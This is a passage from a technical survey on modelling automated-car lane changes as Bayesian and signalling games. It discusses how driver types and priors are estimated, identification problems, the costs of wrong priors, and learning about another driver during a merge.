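*HCOMC* names the Harsanyi transformation but assigns probabilities to the follower's actions (a mixed strategy), not to driving styles. The car changing lanes uses these probabilities to calculate its expected payoff. In a Bayesian game, if a count finds that 40 per cent of following drivers are aggressive, and only these drivers hold their speed, the chance of meeting a driver who holds is 0.4.

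Suppose that both drivers choose at the same moment and that every following driver prefers to yield only if the other car merges. In a mixed equilibrium, each following driver must then hold his speed with probability 1/3, the threshold at which the merging driver is indifferent. This threshold depends on the merging driver's losses from a failed merge, so it can change even if the following drivers do not, and counting aggressive drivers would not help a modeller find it.

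A mixed strategy is also hard to justify in a Stackelberg game, because a follower who has seen the leader's move usually has one best response and no reason to choose at random. The leader is uncertain about that response mainly because he does not know what kind of driver the follower is. The Harsanyi transformation was designed for this kind of uncertainty, but it requires a list of driving styles, a response for each, and a prior over the styles.

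*HLCG* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a related approach, with one decision model for automated cars and another for human drivers with different driving styles. The payoffs combine safety, efficiency and comfort. In simulations, the full system did better than traditional game theory on all three and reduced the waves of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic. The system also includes new methods for following other cars and planning a path, so these results do not show how much the treatment of hidden styles contributes.

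### A hidden move treated as a hidden payoff

Some models are described as games of incomplete information but contain no types. In *Automatic Lane-Changing Decision Based on Single-Step Dynamic Game with Incomplete Information*, Wang, Xu and Deng (2021) consider an automated car trying to move in front of another car. The automated car has radar and can work out both cars' payoffs, but the other car has no radio link and cannot. Wang, Xu and Deng therefore call the game one of incomplete information.

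They then draw the game as a tree, with a dashed line to show that the following driver does not know whether the automated car will change lanes. Since this is equivalent to both cars deciding at once, they solve it as a simultaneous-move game. The game therefore includes imperfect information, because the following driver has not seen the other car's move, but it leaves out his uncertainty about payoffs, since it has no draw by Nature, no types and no prior.

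Their formulas show how little is hidden. Each car's total payoff is 0.5 times a safety score, plus 0.3 times a speed score, plus 0.2 times a comfort score. The safety score is 1 if the gap is at least the required safe distance, and falls as the gap shortens. At half the safe distance, it is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2), or about 0.58. The speed score is the difference between the speed of the car ahead and the car's own speed, divided by its own speed.

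Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second. The car ahead is at a safe distance and travelling at 20. Traffic in the next lane is travelling at 27.5, but the gap there is only half the safe distance. Leaving comfort aside, staying is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.44 and changing lanes is worth 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.32, so the car stays in its lane.

Every car has the same three weights, for safety, speed and comfort. The automated car works out the other driver's best reply to each of its own actions, then chooses the action with the best result. It can do this only because it assumes that it knows the other driver's weights. In a Bayesian version, a cautious driver might put 0.7 on safety and an aggressive one 0.2, and the automated car would need a probability for each type of driver. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Application of Game Theory to Interactive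 Lane Change Decision Making*, comes closer to this. Its automated car estimates how aggressive the other driver is during a game of incomplete information, and it changed lanes more efficiently as a result.

### Recorded drivers and simulated ones

Most of the evidence for the recent models whose papers name the transformation comes from simulated traffic. In *HCOMC*, for example, a formula calculates each simulated human driver's acceleration from the car's speed and the gap ahead, with a reaction delay and some errors of judgement added. Every simulated human takes exactly 4 seconds to change lanes. In a driving simulator study by Wang, Xu and Deng, 83 people made 672 lane changes, which took 5.17 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87 seconds.

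*HCOMC* criticises earlier studies for assuming that human drivers strictly follow one vehicle model and for expecting too much cooperation from them. It adds delays and errors to its simulated drivers, but they still behave as its designers think people do. If real drivers respond to an automated car differently, for instance by closing gaps because they expect it to back down, the simulation won't show it. Such tests can show that a method works under its own assumptions and how it compares with other methods under the same ones, but a reduction in accidents among simulated drivers is weak evidence about accidents among real ones.

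In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, the human drivers have driving styles taken from highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. The recorded drivers never met the simulated automated car, so the recordings can't show how they would have reacted to it.

The same difficulty limits tests that compare a model's decisions directly with recordings. The Waterloo thesis compares its automated car's decisions and paths with those of human drivers in the same conditions. Shao, Zhang and colleagues used NGSIM to calibrate and check a model with aggressive and conservative drivers. When a model merges, the recording shows how the following driver responded only if the recorded driver merged at the same moment. Recordings are therefore a good test of whether a model predicts what people do, but a poor test of whether a car that follows the model would be safe.

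Putting people in a simulator with the automated car avoids this problem, because they can react to whatever the car does. Wang, Xu and Deng connected real control equipment to a simulated road and reported that their car was safer, faster and more comfortable than human drivers. However, they used their 83 volunteers only to measure how people change lanes, not how a following driver responds to a lane change.

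*Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment on these interactions with three human drivers who had different driving tendencies. With so few drivers, the effect of a driving style cannot be separated from the habits of the person who represented it.

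## Where do driver types and their probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

The merge game's two driver temperaments, its payoffs and its prior of 40 aggressive drivers in every 100 were all assumptions. Researchers can't look up the real values, so they have to infer them from what drivers say about themselves or from how their cars move.

### Asking drivers

The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory is a questionnaire with statements such as "enjoy the excitement of dangerous driving". Researchers created it in Israel in 2004 with 44 items, according to *The Bulgarian Version of the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory*. The original covers eight styles, which *Effect of personality traits on driving style* groups into four broad domains.

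The list of styles differs between translations of the questionnaire. The Bulgarian version in *Interconnection between Driving Style, Traffic Locus of Control, and Impulsivity* has 57 items and eight styles. The Chinese version in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Attitudes Toward Accompanied Driving* has 32 items and only four styles: risky, angry, careful and anxious. A modeller who relies on these questionnaires would therefore start with different driver types in Bulgaria and China.

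The questionnaire gives each driver a score on every style rather than a single label. To turn scores into types, the modeller has to choose the score at which a driver counts as "angry", and that cutoff also sets the share of angry drivers in the prior. The scores do not show what an anxious driver does when another car moves in front of him, so the payoffs must come from elsewhere. But drivers can report their motives in a questionnaire, and a camera above the road cannot record those.

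### Sorting recorded drivers into groups

Most driver types in lane-changing models come from recorded movement. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics*, used one day of location data from 34,167 ride-hailing drivers in Chengdu, China. They described each driver by the average and standard deviation of their speed, acceleration and braking. They then applied *k*-means clustering, which divides the drivers into *k* groups so that each driver is as close as possible to the centre of their group.

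Adding groups always improves the fit, so the method needs a stopping rule. Liu and colleagues used the "elbow" rule, which stops adding groups once each new one improves the fit only slightly. This gave three groups, which they named aggressive (19 per cent of drivers), normal (54 per cent) and cautious (27 per cent). A modeller could use these shares as a prior.

Studies often use three driving styles. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) notes that most earlier studies define two or three. Sometimes researchers choose the number in advance, as in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026), which sets *k* to 3 to get aggressive, normal and conservative drivers. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) uses a statistical rule to choose the number and also arrives at three, but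 these are patterns of acceleration from a single driver.

A clustering score measures how compact and well separated the groups are. It does not measure whether the drivers in a group would react the same way to a merging car, which is how the game must define types. Two types are enough for the original merge game because the merging driver's payoff depends only on whether the other driver yields. Ten driving styles that all yield could count as one type in that game, but they might have to be separated if the gap were shorter.

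The method used to sort drivers into types can also determine the prior. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) ranked drivers by a combination of speed and acceleration and split them into equal thirds, so a third of the drivers are aggressive by definition. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) first uses fixed limits on speed and time to collision to pick out aggressive drivers, then looks for moderate drivers in the densest part of the remaining data, on the assumption that most people drive moderately.

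Features such as speed can also reflect traffic conditions rather than the driver's temperament. In the Chinese motorway data that Lu and colleagues used, the "conservative" third averaged 2.3 metres per second (about 8 kilometres an hour), and the "aggressive" third averaged 15.1 metres per second. Drivers averaging 8 kilometres an hour on a motorway are probably in a traffic jam.

### Inferring what drivers want

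Once similar drivers are grouped, their payoffs are still unknown. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates these by looking for the weights on safety, speed and other goals that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice.

In the earlier lane-changing formulas, staying in lane scored 1 for safety and −0.2 for speed, while changing lanes scored 0.58 and 0.1. If a driver puts a weight of *w* on safety and the rest on speed, changing lanes is better for him only if *w* is below about 0.42. Changing lanes here therefore suggests that his *w* is below that value, and watching him in other situations narrows the range. In practice, the methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

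*HAD-Gen* (2025) combines the two steps. It first clusters drivers by the share of time they spend in high-risk situations, then estimates separate weights for cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. The weights differed clearly between styles, and the aggressive drivers' weights favoured following the car in front closely. Part of this difference is expected because the method grouped the drivers by risk.

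#### How much a driver cares about others

Weights on a driver's own safety and speed leave out courtesy. Psychologists measure a person's concern for others by *social value orientation* (SVO), which describes how he would divide rewards between himself and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought this measure into a driving game. They write it as an angle, φ, that combines the driver's own reward, *r*₁, with the other driver's reward, *r*₂:

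utility = cos(φ) × *r*₁ + sin(φ) × *r*₂

An egoistic driver has an angle of about 0° and cares only about his own reward. A prosocial driver has an angle of about 45° and gives equal weight to his own reward and the other person's. An altruistic driver, at 90°, cares only about the other person's reward, and a competitive driver, at −45°, wants to get more than the other person.

Suppose that yielding gives the following driver a payoff of −1 and the merging driver a payoff of 3, and that holding speed gives both of them 0. The following driver yields if 3 sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which means φ is above about 18°. "Courteous" and "aggressive" drivers are then those above and below a cutoff on a continuous scale, and the cutoff rises if yielding becomes worse for the following driver.

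Laboratory studies supply a possible prior over driver types. Schwarting and colleagues report that about 50 per cent of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are individualistic, or egoistic. But these figures come from experiments in which people divided rewards, and someone who shares money fairly may still close a gap to keep another driver out.

Schwarting and colleagues therefore also estimated the angle from driving. They predicted each car's path for a range of angles and chose the angle whose prediction came closest to the real path. They tested this on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings, comparing the squared error in predicted position with that of a model in which drivers do not respond to each other:

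| Model | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 5% |
| Game with the best constant angle for each driver | 18% |
| Game with an angle that changes during the merge | 25% |

Caring about others clearly helps to explain these merges, but the best results came from letting the angle change within a few seconds. In one merge, the following driver looked egoistic at first, became more prosocial as he dropped back to open a gap, and looked egoistic again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers were also more competitive on average than the drivers they merged in front of. Competitive people are probably no more likely than others to be the ones merging, so the estimated angle probably reflects the situation as well as the person.

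### A lane-change game with measured types

The Waterloo thesis, *Application of Game Theory to Interactive Lane Change Decision Making*, contains an early version of a model that builds a Bayesian game from recordings of drivers. In the later version, *Eliminating Uncertainty of Driver's Social Preferences*, Deng, Khajepour and colleagues define the players, actions, types, type-dependent payoffs and prior in Harsanyi's way, with Nature drawing the types. An automated car is trying to change lanes, and its main opponent is the human driver behind the gap.

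The payoffs have three parts: safety, with a weight of 5; reaching a higher speed, with a weight of 3; and a penalty for unnecessary lane changes, with a weight of 1.5. Safety depends on how hard the rear car would have to brake if the front car braked at 2 metres per second squared and the rear driver took a second to react. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, the rear car would also need to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the front car is travelling at only 25 metres per second, the figure rises to 2.9.

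#### The types

Deng and colleagues took their types from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They looked at how drivers responded when another car cut in front of them, and sorted them by distance, relative speed and acceleration. They avoided clustering because they wanted readers to be able to see why a driver belonged to a class, so they set thresholds for each measure instead:

| Type | Share of drivers | Average distance to the car in front | Average desired headway |
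| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | about 20% | 45.0 m | 1.17 s |
| Moderate | about 60% | 37.1 m | 0.70 s |
| Aggressive | about 20% | 27.9 m | 0.41 s |

Headway is the time a car needs to cover the distance to the car in front. The headways in the table come from fitting a standard car-following formula to each group, and they control the simulated drivers in the tests. The shares depend on the thresholds, which Deng and colleagues chose partly with the shares in mind, so they are not purely a finding about German drivers.

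#### Placing a driver on the risk-response diagram

The automated car judges the driver behind it with a *risk-response diagram* rather than these shares. The horizontal axis shows headway, as a measure of risk, and the vertical axis shows the driver's response. A driver who speeds up when the headway is short is aggressive, and one who hangs back when it is long is cautious. The slope of the line from the origin to the driver's point measures how aggressive the driver is.

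To measure the response, the model predicts how far the driver will travel in the next 3 seconds and compares this with the shortest and longest distances he could cover. If he could travel between 70 and 110 metres and the prediction is 100, his response is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Dividing this by his headway of 1.5 seconds gives a slope of 0.5. A driver with a response of 0.5 at a headway of 2 seconds has a slope of 0.25, so he counts as less aggressive.

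Because the prediction is uncertain, the model treats aggressiveness as normally distributed around the estimate. The automated car then averages its payoff over the possible values, as a player in a Bayesian game should. However, the published formula includes only values within one standard deviation of the estimate, which leaves out about 16 per cent of the distribution on the aggressive side. This omission could matter, because in the merge game with a loss of 60, a 5 per cent chance of meeting a driver who holds his speed was enough to make waiting the better choice.

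#### The results

Deng and colleagues simulated 120 lane changes with each type of driver. They compared the full model with a version that did not identify drivers and assumed that everyone was moderate:

| Driver behind the gap | Collisions, full model | Collisions, "everyone is moderate" | Successful lane changes, full model | Successful lane changes, "everyone is moderate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
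| Cautious | 0% | 2.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| Moderate | 0% | 6.7% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Aggressive | 0% | 10.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% |

The simpler version did worst against aggressive drivers, as one would expect if it treated them as moderate. But it also had 8 collisions in 120 encounters with moderate drivers, where its assumption was correct, so using the correct type was not enough to prevent collisions. The full model probably also benefited from tracking what each driver was doing at that moment.

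None of the 360 runs ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per cent, which would be very high for a real car. The simulated drivers also came from the same three categories that the model's designers had in mind. In some tests, the driver behind the gap switched from moderate to cautious or aggressive mid-run, so even in these simulations a driver's "type" is not a lasting trait.

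### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose there is a car on the slip road and the following driver does not slow down. He may be impatient. He may be willing to brake but expect the other driver to wait. Or he may have been looking at his mirror and not have seen the other car.

In the earlier example where the following driver's choice depended on what he expected, he got 0 from yielding, 1 from holding his speed if the other car waited, and −1 from holding if it merged. He held if he put the chance of a merge below 1/2. If he cares more about keeping his speed and gets 3 instead of 1, he holds whenever he puts that chance below 3/4. A driver with the first payoffs who puts the chance at 0.4 holds his speed, and so does one with the second payoffs who puts it at 0.7. A driver who has not seen the other car acts as if the chance were zero, so he holds with either set of payoffs.

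If 40 drivers in 100 hold their speed, a modeller cannot tell from that number how many belong to each group. This is called an *identification problem*. Different explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind will not show which one is right. A prior of "40 per cent aggressive" may still predict the next hundred encounters well, as long as nothing changes.

The explanations predict different behaviour once somebody does something new. If the merging driver edges towards the lane, a driver who expected him to wait may now brake, while a determined driver or one who still hasn't looked will keep going. Sounding the horn could help with the inattentive driver but not with the determined one. An automated car that learned its types from merges in which it never edged forward would have little basis for predicting which of these reactions to expect.

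Some models explain merging without reference to motives. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* describes gap-acceptance models, in which a driver merges if the gap is longer than his personal minimum. That minimum could reflect impatience, driving skill or a belief about the driver behind, and the model can be used without determining which.

Social value orientation has its own identification problem. The formula needs one reward for the driver and another for everyone else, but *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers. A driver who brakes to avoid a crash might be considerate or just want to protect his car. Schwarting and colleagues found that the angle cannot be estimated unless the drivers affect each other. Their estimate was inaccurate while the cars were still far apart, because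 an egoist and an altruist drive in much the same way on an empty road.

Even a good fit to one driver's movements may leave his preferences unclear. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, simulated a driver whose desired headway varied at random over a range starting at 0.60 seconds and 0.73 seconds wide. They tried to recover these two numbers from his path. One method estimated a start of 0.82 and a width of 0.31, and another estimated 0.55 and 0.80. The true range and both estimates have nearly the same average headway, 0.95 to 0.98 seconds. The average could be estimated well from the path, but the path contained little information about how much the driver varied around it.

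### Does a driver keep his style?

Harsanyi's types can be permanent, such as being impatient by nature, or temporary, such as being late for a flight today. If driving style is a lasting trait, a modeller can measure the share of drivers of each type once and use it as the prior on any road at any hour, but if style is a passing state, the shares depend on when and where the modeller measured them.

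The highD recordings cannot show whether one driver usually keeps a shorter distance than another. The cameras cover 420 metres of road, which a car travelling at 30 metres per second crosses in 14 seconds, so the recordings only show which driver kept the shorter distance during that time.

The Chengdu data cover the same drivers over a longer time. Liu and colleagues divided the day into rush hour, quieter daytime periods and night, and classified the drivers again within each, so that a driver counted as aggressive only relative to others in similar traffic. Of the 3,130 drivers who appeared in all three periods, only 31.79 per cent had the same style in all of them.

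Most drivers still seem to vary around a style of their own, although that result looks like strong evidence against a lasting trait. If every driver received a new style at random in each period, in the proportions 19, 54 and 27 per cent, about 18 per cent would keep the same one. Roughly a fifth would switch between aggressive and cautious from one period to the next, but only 3.93 per cent of the real drivers did. The comparison is rough because the shares differed between periods, with more aggressive drivers at night.

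Some of the changes may also be measurement error. The average driver in the Chengdu data was recorded for only 47 minutes. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* found that measures of speeding and phone use took roughly 50 to 120 trips to stabilise for most drivers.

Experiments can repeat the same traffic conditions. Zhou and colleagues also used recordings of 11 people who each followed an automated car up to 12 times while it repeated the same programme of speeds. They point out that researchers need repeated observations like these to separate variation in one driver's behaviour from stable differences between drivers.

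Some drivers change style during a single experiment. In *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 of 23 participants kept one style throughout, 8 moved between moderate and either aggressive or conservative, and 2 moved between aggressive and conservative. *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* tracked 17 people in a simulator. Most were cautious at the start and end of the trip and more aggressive in the middle, but four were frequently aggressive.

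Some drivers also behave more consistently than others. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) found that most mild drivers behaved within a narrow range, while the drivers who varied most came from the normal and dynamic groups. A single observation may therefore reveal more about a mild driver than about one whose behaviour varies more.

These results fit the review *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), which separates a driver's long-term style from short-term features that depend on the interaction. A modeller could include both by giving each driver a style and a current state, such as "usually courteous, but in a hurry". With three styles and two states, each driver has six possible types, and the modeller needs a probability for each.

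### What a wrong prior costs

In the symmetric equilibrium at the narrow gap, a driver went if *t*, the value to him of going first, was above 0.618, and he expected 61.8 per cent of other drivers to yield.

Suppose everyone still believes this and uses the same cutoff, but most drivers on this street are in a hurry, and only 40 per cent have a *t* below 0.618. A driver with *t* = 0.8 still expects 0.112 from going, so he goes. But he gains 0.8 only 40 per cent of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so he gets 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.28 on average, whereas he would have got 0 by yielding.

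| Share of other drivers who yield | Payoff from going at *t* = 0.8 | Chance that both go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 61.8% | 0.112 | 38.2% |
| 55.6% | 0 | 44.4% |
| 40% | −0.28 | 60% |

An error in the prior changes this driver's best action only if the assumed and true shares of drivers who yield fall on opposite sides of his break-even point, which is 55.6 per cent. If 58 per cent of the others actually yielded, he would overestimate his payoff but would still be right to go. The accuracy of the prior therefore matters most when a driver is close to indifferent.

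Drivers who are too pessimistic also lose out. A driver with *t* = 0.5 yields because he expects a payoff of −0.073 from going. If 90 per cent of the others actually yield, the expected payoff from going is 0.35, and he gives that up every time. His mistake causes delays instead of collisions, so he has less reason to notice it.

### Taking a prior abroad

Lu and colleagues tested what happens when a model of driving moves to another country. They trained it on German motorway data, then applied it to Chinese and American data, either unchanged or after adjusting it with a small local sample. They compared the simulated cars' time to collision, the time until two cars would collide at their current speeds, with that of the recorded drivers:

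| Move | Error with the German model unchanged | Error after adjustment | Local data used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany to China | 5.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.33% |
| Germany to the USA | 5.3 s | 0.42 s | 2.2% |

The small amount of local data needed is encouraging. Lu and colleagues attribute the differences between the countries to driving culture, but their data cannot separate the effect of culture from that of traffic, because the German cars mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second and the others at 0 to 25. A model trained on German data might make similar errors on a congested German motorway.

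Driver type labels also don't transfer well between countries. The "conservative" American drivers had an average acceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared, while the "aggressive" Chinese drivers averaged 0.39. Drivers were ranked only against others from the same country, so "20 per cent aggressive" may describe very different people in each.

Local rules can also change the share of each driver type. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chengdu had relatively few aggressive ride-hailing drivers because the city required tracking devices in their cars and gave the authorities access to the data. If that is right, a prior from Chengdu might not even suit ride-hailing drivers in another Chinese city.

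### Making the model less dependent on one prior

One response is to replace the short list of styles with a continuous scale, as Deng and colleagues do with aggressiveness. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) treats both a driver's social value orientation and the weights the driver puts on their own goals as hidden. Continuous values avoid arbitrary boundaries between styles, but they make a driver's type harder to identify, because more combinations of values can explain the same behaviour.

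The prior can also depend on the situation. Suppose that 40 per cent of following drivers are aggressive at rush hour and 20 per cent at other times, and that half of all merges happen at rush hour. A merging driver who knows only the overall figure of 30 per cent always merges and gets 3 − 9 × 0.3 = 0.3 on average. One who knows both figures waits at rush hour and merges at other times, which gives him an average of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) goes further and calculates a probability for each of three styles from the car's recent movements. However, distinguishing more situations leaves fewer observations for each estimate.

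A modeller who is unsure of the prior can also plan for a range. If the share of aggressive drivers is between 20 and 40 per cent, merging is worth 1.2 at the lowest share and −0.6 at the highest. A driver who wants the best result in the worst case waits. A less cautious rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the payoff lost by not knowing the true share. His largest possible regret is 1.2 if he waits and 0.6 if he merges, so under this rule he merges.

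The most cautious approach ignores probabilities and prepares for anything the other driver might do. In the merge game, that means never merging, since the other driver might always hold his speed. Even if 99 per cent of drivers were courteous, never merging would give up an average of 2.91 per encounter. Deng and colleagues blame this kind of reasoning for making automated cars too timid. Lin and Tian warn that control methods built to tolerate uncertainty can lack agility when traffic changes quickly.

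At the narrow gap, a little caution greatly reduces the share of drivers who go. If drivers plan for as few as 55 per cent of others yielding, instead of 61.8 per cent, only those with a *t* above 0.82 go. With *t* spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the share who go from 38 to 18 per cent. If they plan for 40 per cent, the cutoff is 1.5, which is higher than anyone's *t*. Every driver then yields, so the two cars wait for each other even though either could safely have gone.

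## How can one driver learn another's type during a manoeuvre?

A merge takes several seconds, and the merging driver can use that time to find out what kind of driver is behind the gap. In the game described so far, he makes only one decision, after at most a glance in the mirror. If the game is instead played over time, he can update his beliefs during the manoeuvre, and the following driver may know this and act accordingly.

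### Watching for a second before merging

Suppose the merging driver draws level with the gap and watches the following car for a second. A courteous driver slows a little in that second with probability 0.8, and an aggressive one does so with probability 0.3, perhaps because the traffic ahead of him is slowing.

With 40 aggressive drivers in every 100, the arithmetic is the same as for the glance in the mirror. Merging is worth 1.2 if the other car slows and −3.3 if it does not, so the merging driver should merge only if it slows. Watching is therefore worth 0.72, before subtracting any loss from delay.

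If both types slowed equally often, the merging driver would learn nothing about the following driver's type by watching. For example, if each type slows with probability 0.6, then 36 courteous and 24 aggressive drivers slow out of every 100. The probability that a driver who slows is aggressive is 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4, the same as before the merging driver watched. It is also 0.4 for a driver who does not slow. The expected payoff from merging is −0.6 in both cases, so the merging driver waits.

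Even an informative signal is worthless if it cannot change the decision. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the value of watching depends on the prior:

| Share of aggressive drivers | Best payoff without watching | Best payoff after watching | Value of watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.56 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
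| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merging driver merges whether or not the other car slows if 10 per cent of drivers are aggressive, and waits either way if 60 per cent are. Watching the other car helps him most when his prior probability that its driver is aggressive is near 1/3, where he is undecided between merging and waiting.

Delay can cancel the benefit of watching. Suppose that in a quarter of encounters the gap has gone by the time he has finished watching. If 40 per cent of drivers are aggressive, watching is still worth 0.54, more than the 0 he gets otherwise. If 20 per cent are aggressive, watching is worth 0.75 × 1.56 = 1.17, slightly less than the 1.2 he would get by merging at once.

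The merging driver can also watch for another second. If the car has already slowed once, his probability of "aggressive" is 0.2, so by the table this is worth 0.36. If the car slows again, the probability drops to about 0.09. This calculation assumes the two observations are independent given the other driver's type, which is often false. A car that slows for a queue ahead will probably slow in the next second for the same reason, so the merging driver would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

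### When the signal is a choice

In this example, the following driver slows with a fixed probability, without considering what the merging driver will conclude. Real drivers may slow to influence that conclusion. Game theorists call such a situation a signalling game. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) describes a version in which Nature draws a state at random, a sender who knows the state picks a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal picks an action. On the slip road, the following driver is the sender, that driver's type is the state, and the merging driver is the receiver.

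The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies what every type does at each point where it might have to move, and what each player believes at each of those points. It has to meet two conditions:

- At every point, each type's action is the best one available, given its beliefs and what the other players will do from then on.
- Beliefs follow from the prior and the players' strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever that rule applies.

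Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that no type makes in equilibrium, because such a move has probability zero and the rule would require dividing by zero.

Suppose the following driver can ease off early, which lowers his payoff by 0.5 whatever his type. If the other driver then merges, a courteous following driver gains 2 and an aggressive one loses 1. If the other driver waits, neither type gains or loses anything more. The merging driver's payoffs are the same as before: 3 for merging in front of a courteous driver, −6 for merging in front of an aggressive one and 0 for waiting.

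In one equilibrium, courteous drivers ease off and aggressive drivers do not. The merging driver merges when he sees the other car ease off and waits when he doesn't. A courteous driver nets 1.5, and an aggressive one would lose 1.5 by imitating him. This is a separating equilibrium, because the two types act differently and the merging driver can therefore tell them apart. He gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, as much as he would if he knew the other driver's type from the start.

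In another equilibrium, called a pooling equilibrium because both types act alike, nobody eases off. The merging driver learns nothing, keeps his probability of 0.4 and waits. This equilibrium holds only if he would also wait after seeing someone ease off, which means he must think that such a driver has at least a 1/3 chance of being aggressive. Bayes' rule allows this belief, but it is odd because an aggressive driver loses at least 0.5 by easing off, however the merging driver responds, while a courteous driver might gain. Game theorists often add a condition called the intuitive criterion, which excludes such beliefs and leaves only the separating equilibrium here.

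Pooling is more plausible when one type profits from imitating another. In the earlier lane-change example, a driver who wanted to go faster gained by claiming that his lane was ending. If both types make that claim, the following driver still puts the probability of a mandatory lane change at 30 per cent, and the message has no effect.

#### Eye contact and unannounced merges

In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues (2026) simulate lane changes in which drivers send and read signals. The driver in the main lane may be attentive or distracted, and cooperative or punitive. A punitive driver tailgates anyone who moves in without his consent. The main-lane driver knows whether he is cooperative or punitive but not how attentive he is, so attention is not a type in Harsanyi's sense.

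The joining driver starts with a 75 per cent probability that the other is attentive. An attentive driver makes eye contact 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 5 per cent. Eye contact raises that probability to 98 per cent, and a lack of eye contact lowers it to 24 per cent. Braking is much weaker evidence that the other driver is cooperative. An attentive driver has a 60 per cent chance of being cooperative, and braking raises that only to 73 per cent, because punitive drivers also brake.

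Bitar and colleagues compared encounters without signals, encounters in which the joining driver always announced himself, and encounters in which he could choose to move over without warning. Neither driver knew the other's preferences in these runs:

| | No signals | Always announces | May move over unannounced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses | 0.63% | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| Crashes | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
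| Joining driver's average payoff | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.44 |
| Main-lane driver's average payoff | −1.06 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Surprisingly, hiding one's intention makes everyone safer. This is partly because the game lets the main-lane driver block a lane change he has been warned of but not a sudden one, so sudden changes involve no failed attempts to block. The joining driver in the last column also looks for eye contact before his first move, so he has better information as well as more freedom. In other runs, where the drivers knew each other's preferences, the main-lane driver did slightly worse when the joining driver could move over unannounced than when there were no signals at all.

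#### A signalling game fitted to recorded traffic

*A Discretionary Lane-Changing Decision-Making Mechanism Incorporating Drivers' Heterogeneity* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models optional lane changes in a mix of automated and ordinary cars as a signalling game, in which aggressive and conservative drivers have different payoff functions. Shao and colleagues fitted the model to the NGSIM recordings in two levels, using a genetic algorithm and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A genetic algorithm searches for good values by repeatedly combining and altering the best found so far. In such a two-level fit, the algorithm typically generates candidate payoff values, and the equilibrium calculation predicts what drivers with those payoffs would do.

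In simulations at several traffic densities, the model completed more lane changes than a traditional rule based on available space, and its time to collision was more stable. Because the rule does not represent the other driver's decision, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reading signals.

Shao and colleagues also found that the results changed little when they varied the proportions of driver types. Strong signals could explain this. In the separating equilibrium above, the merging driver learns the other driver's type exactly, so he would act the same way whether 10 or 60 per cent of drivers were aggressive.

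### Is it always better to know?

Free information cannot hurt a person deciding alone, since he can ignore it, but it can hurt a player in a game, because the other player may respond to the fact that he has it. At a narrow gap, for example, a following driver who knows that the other driver has seen him may count on that driver to stop.

In *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, Liu, Masoud and Zhu tested how knowing the other driver's attitude affects a lane change. They modelled the lane change as a Stackelberg game in which the driver changing lanes chooses first. Each driver has an aggressiveness factor, *q*, from −3 to 3. He gives a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻*q*) to defending the space ahead of him and the remaining weight to safety, so the most cautious driver puts about 5 per cent of the weight on space and the most aggressive about 95 per cent.

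They simulated all 49 pairings of seven attitudes under five assumptions:

- Both drivers know each other's attitude.
- The follower knows the lane changer's attitude, but the lane changer assumes the follower is as aggressive as possible.
- The follower knows the lane changer's attitude, but the lane changer assumes the follower is as cautious as possible.
- The lane changer knows the follower's attitude, but the follower assumes the lane changer is as aggressive as possible.
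- The lane changer knows the follower's attitude, but the follower assumes the lane changer is as cautious as possible.

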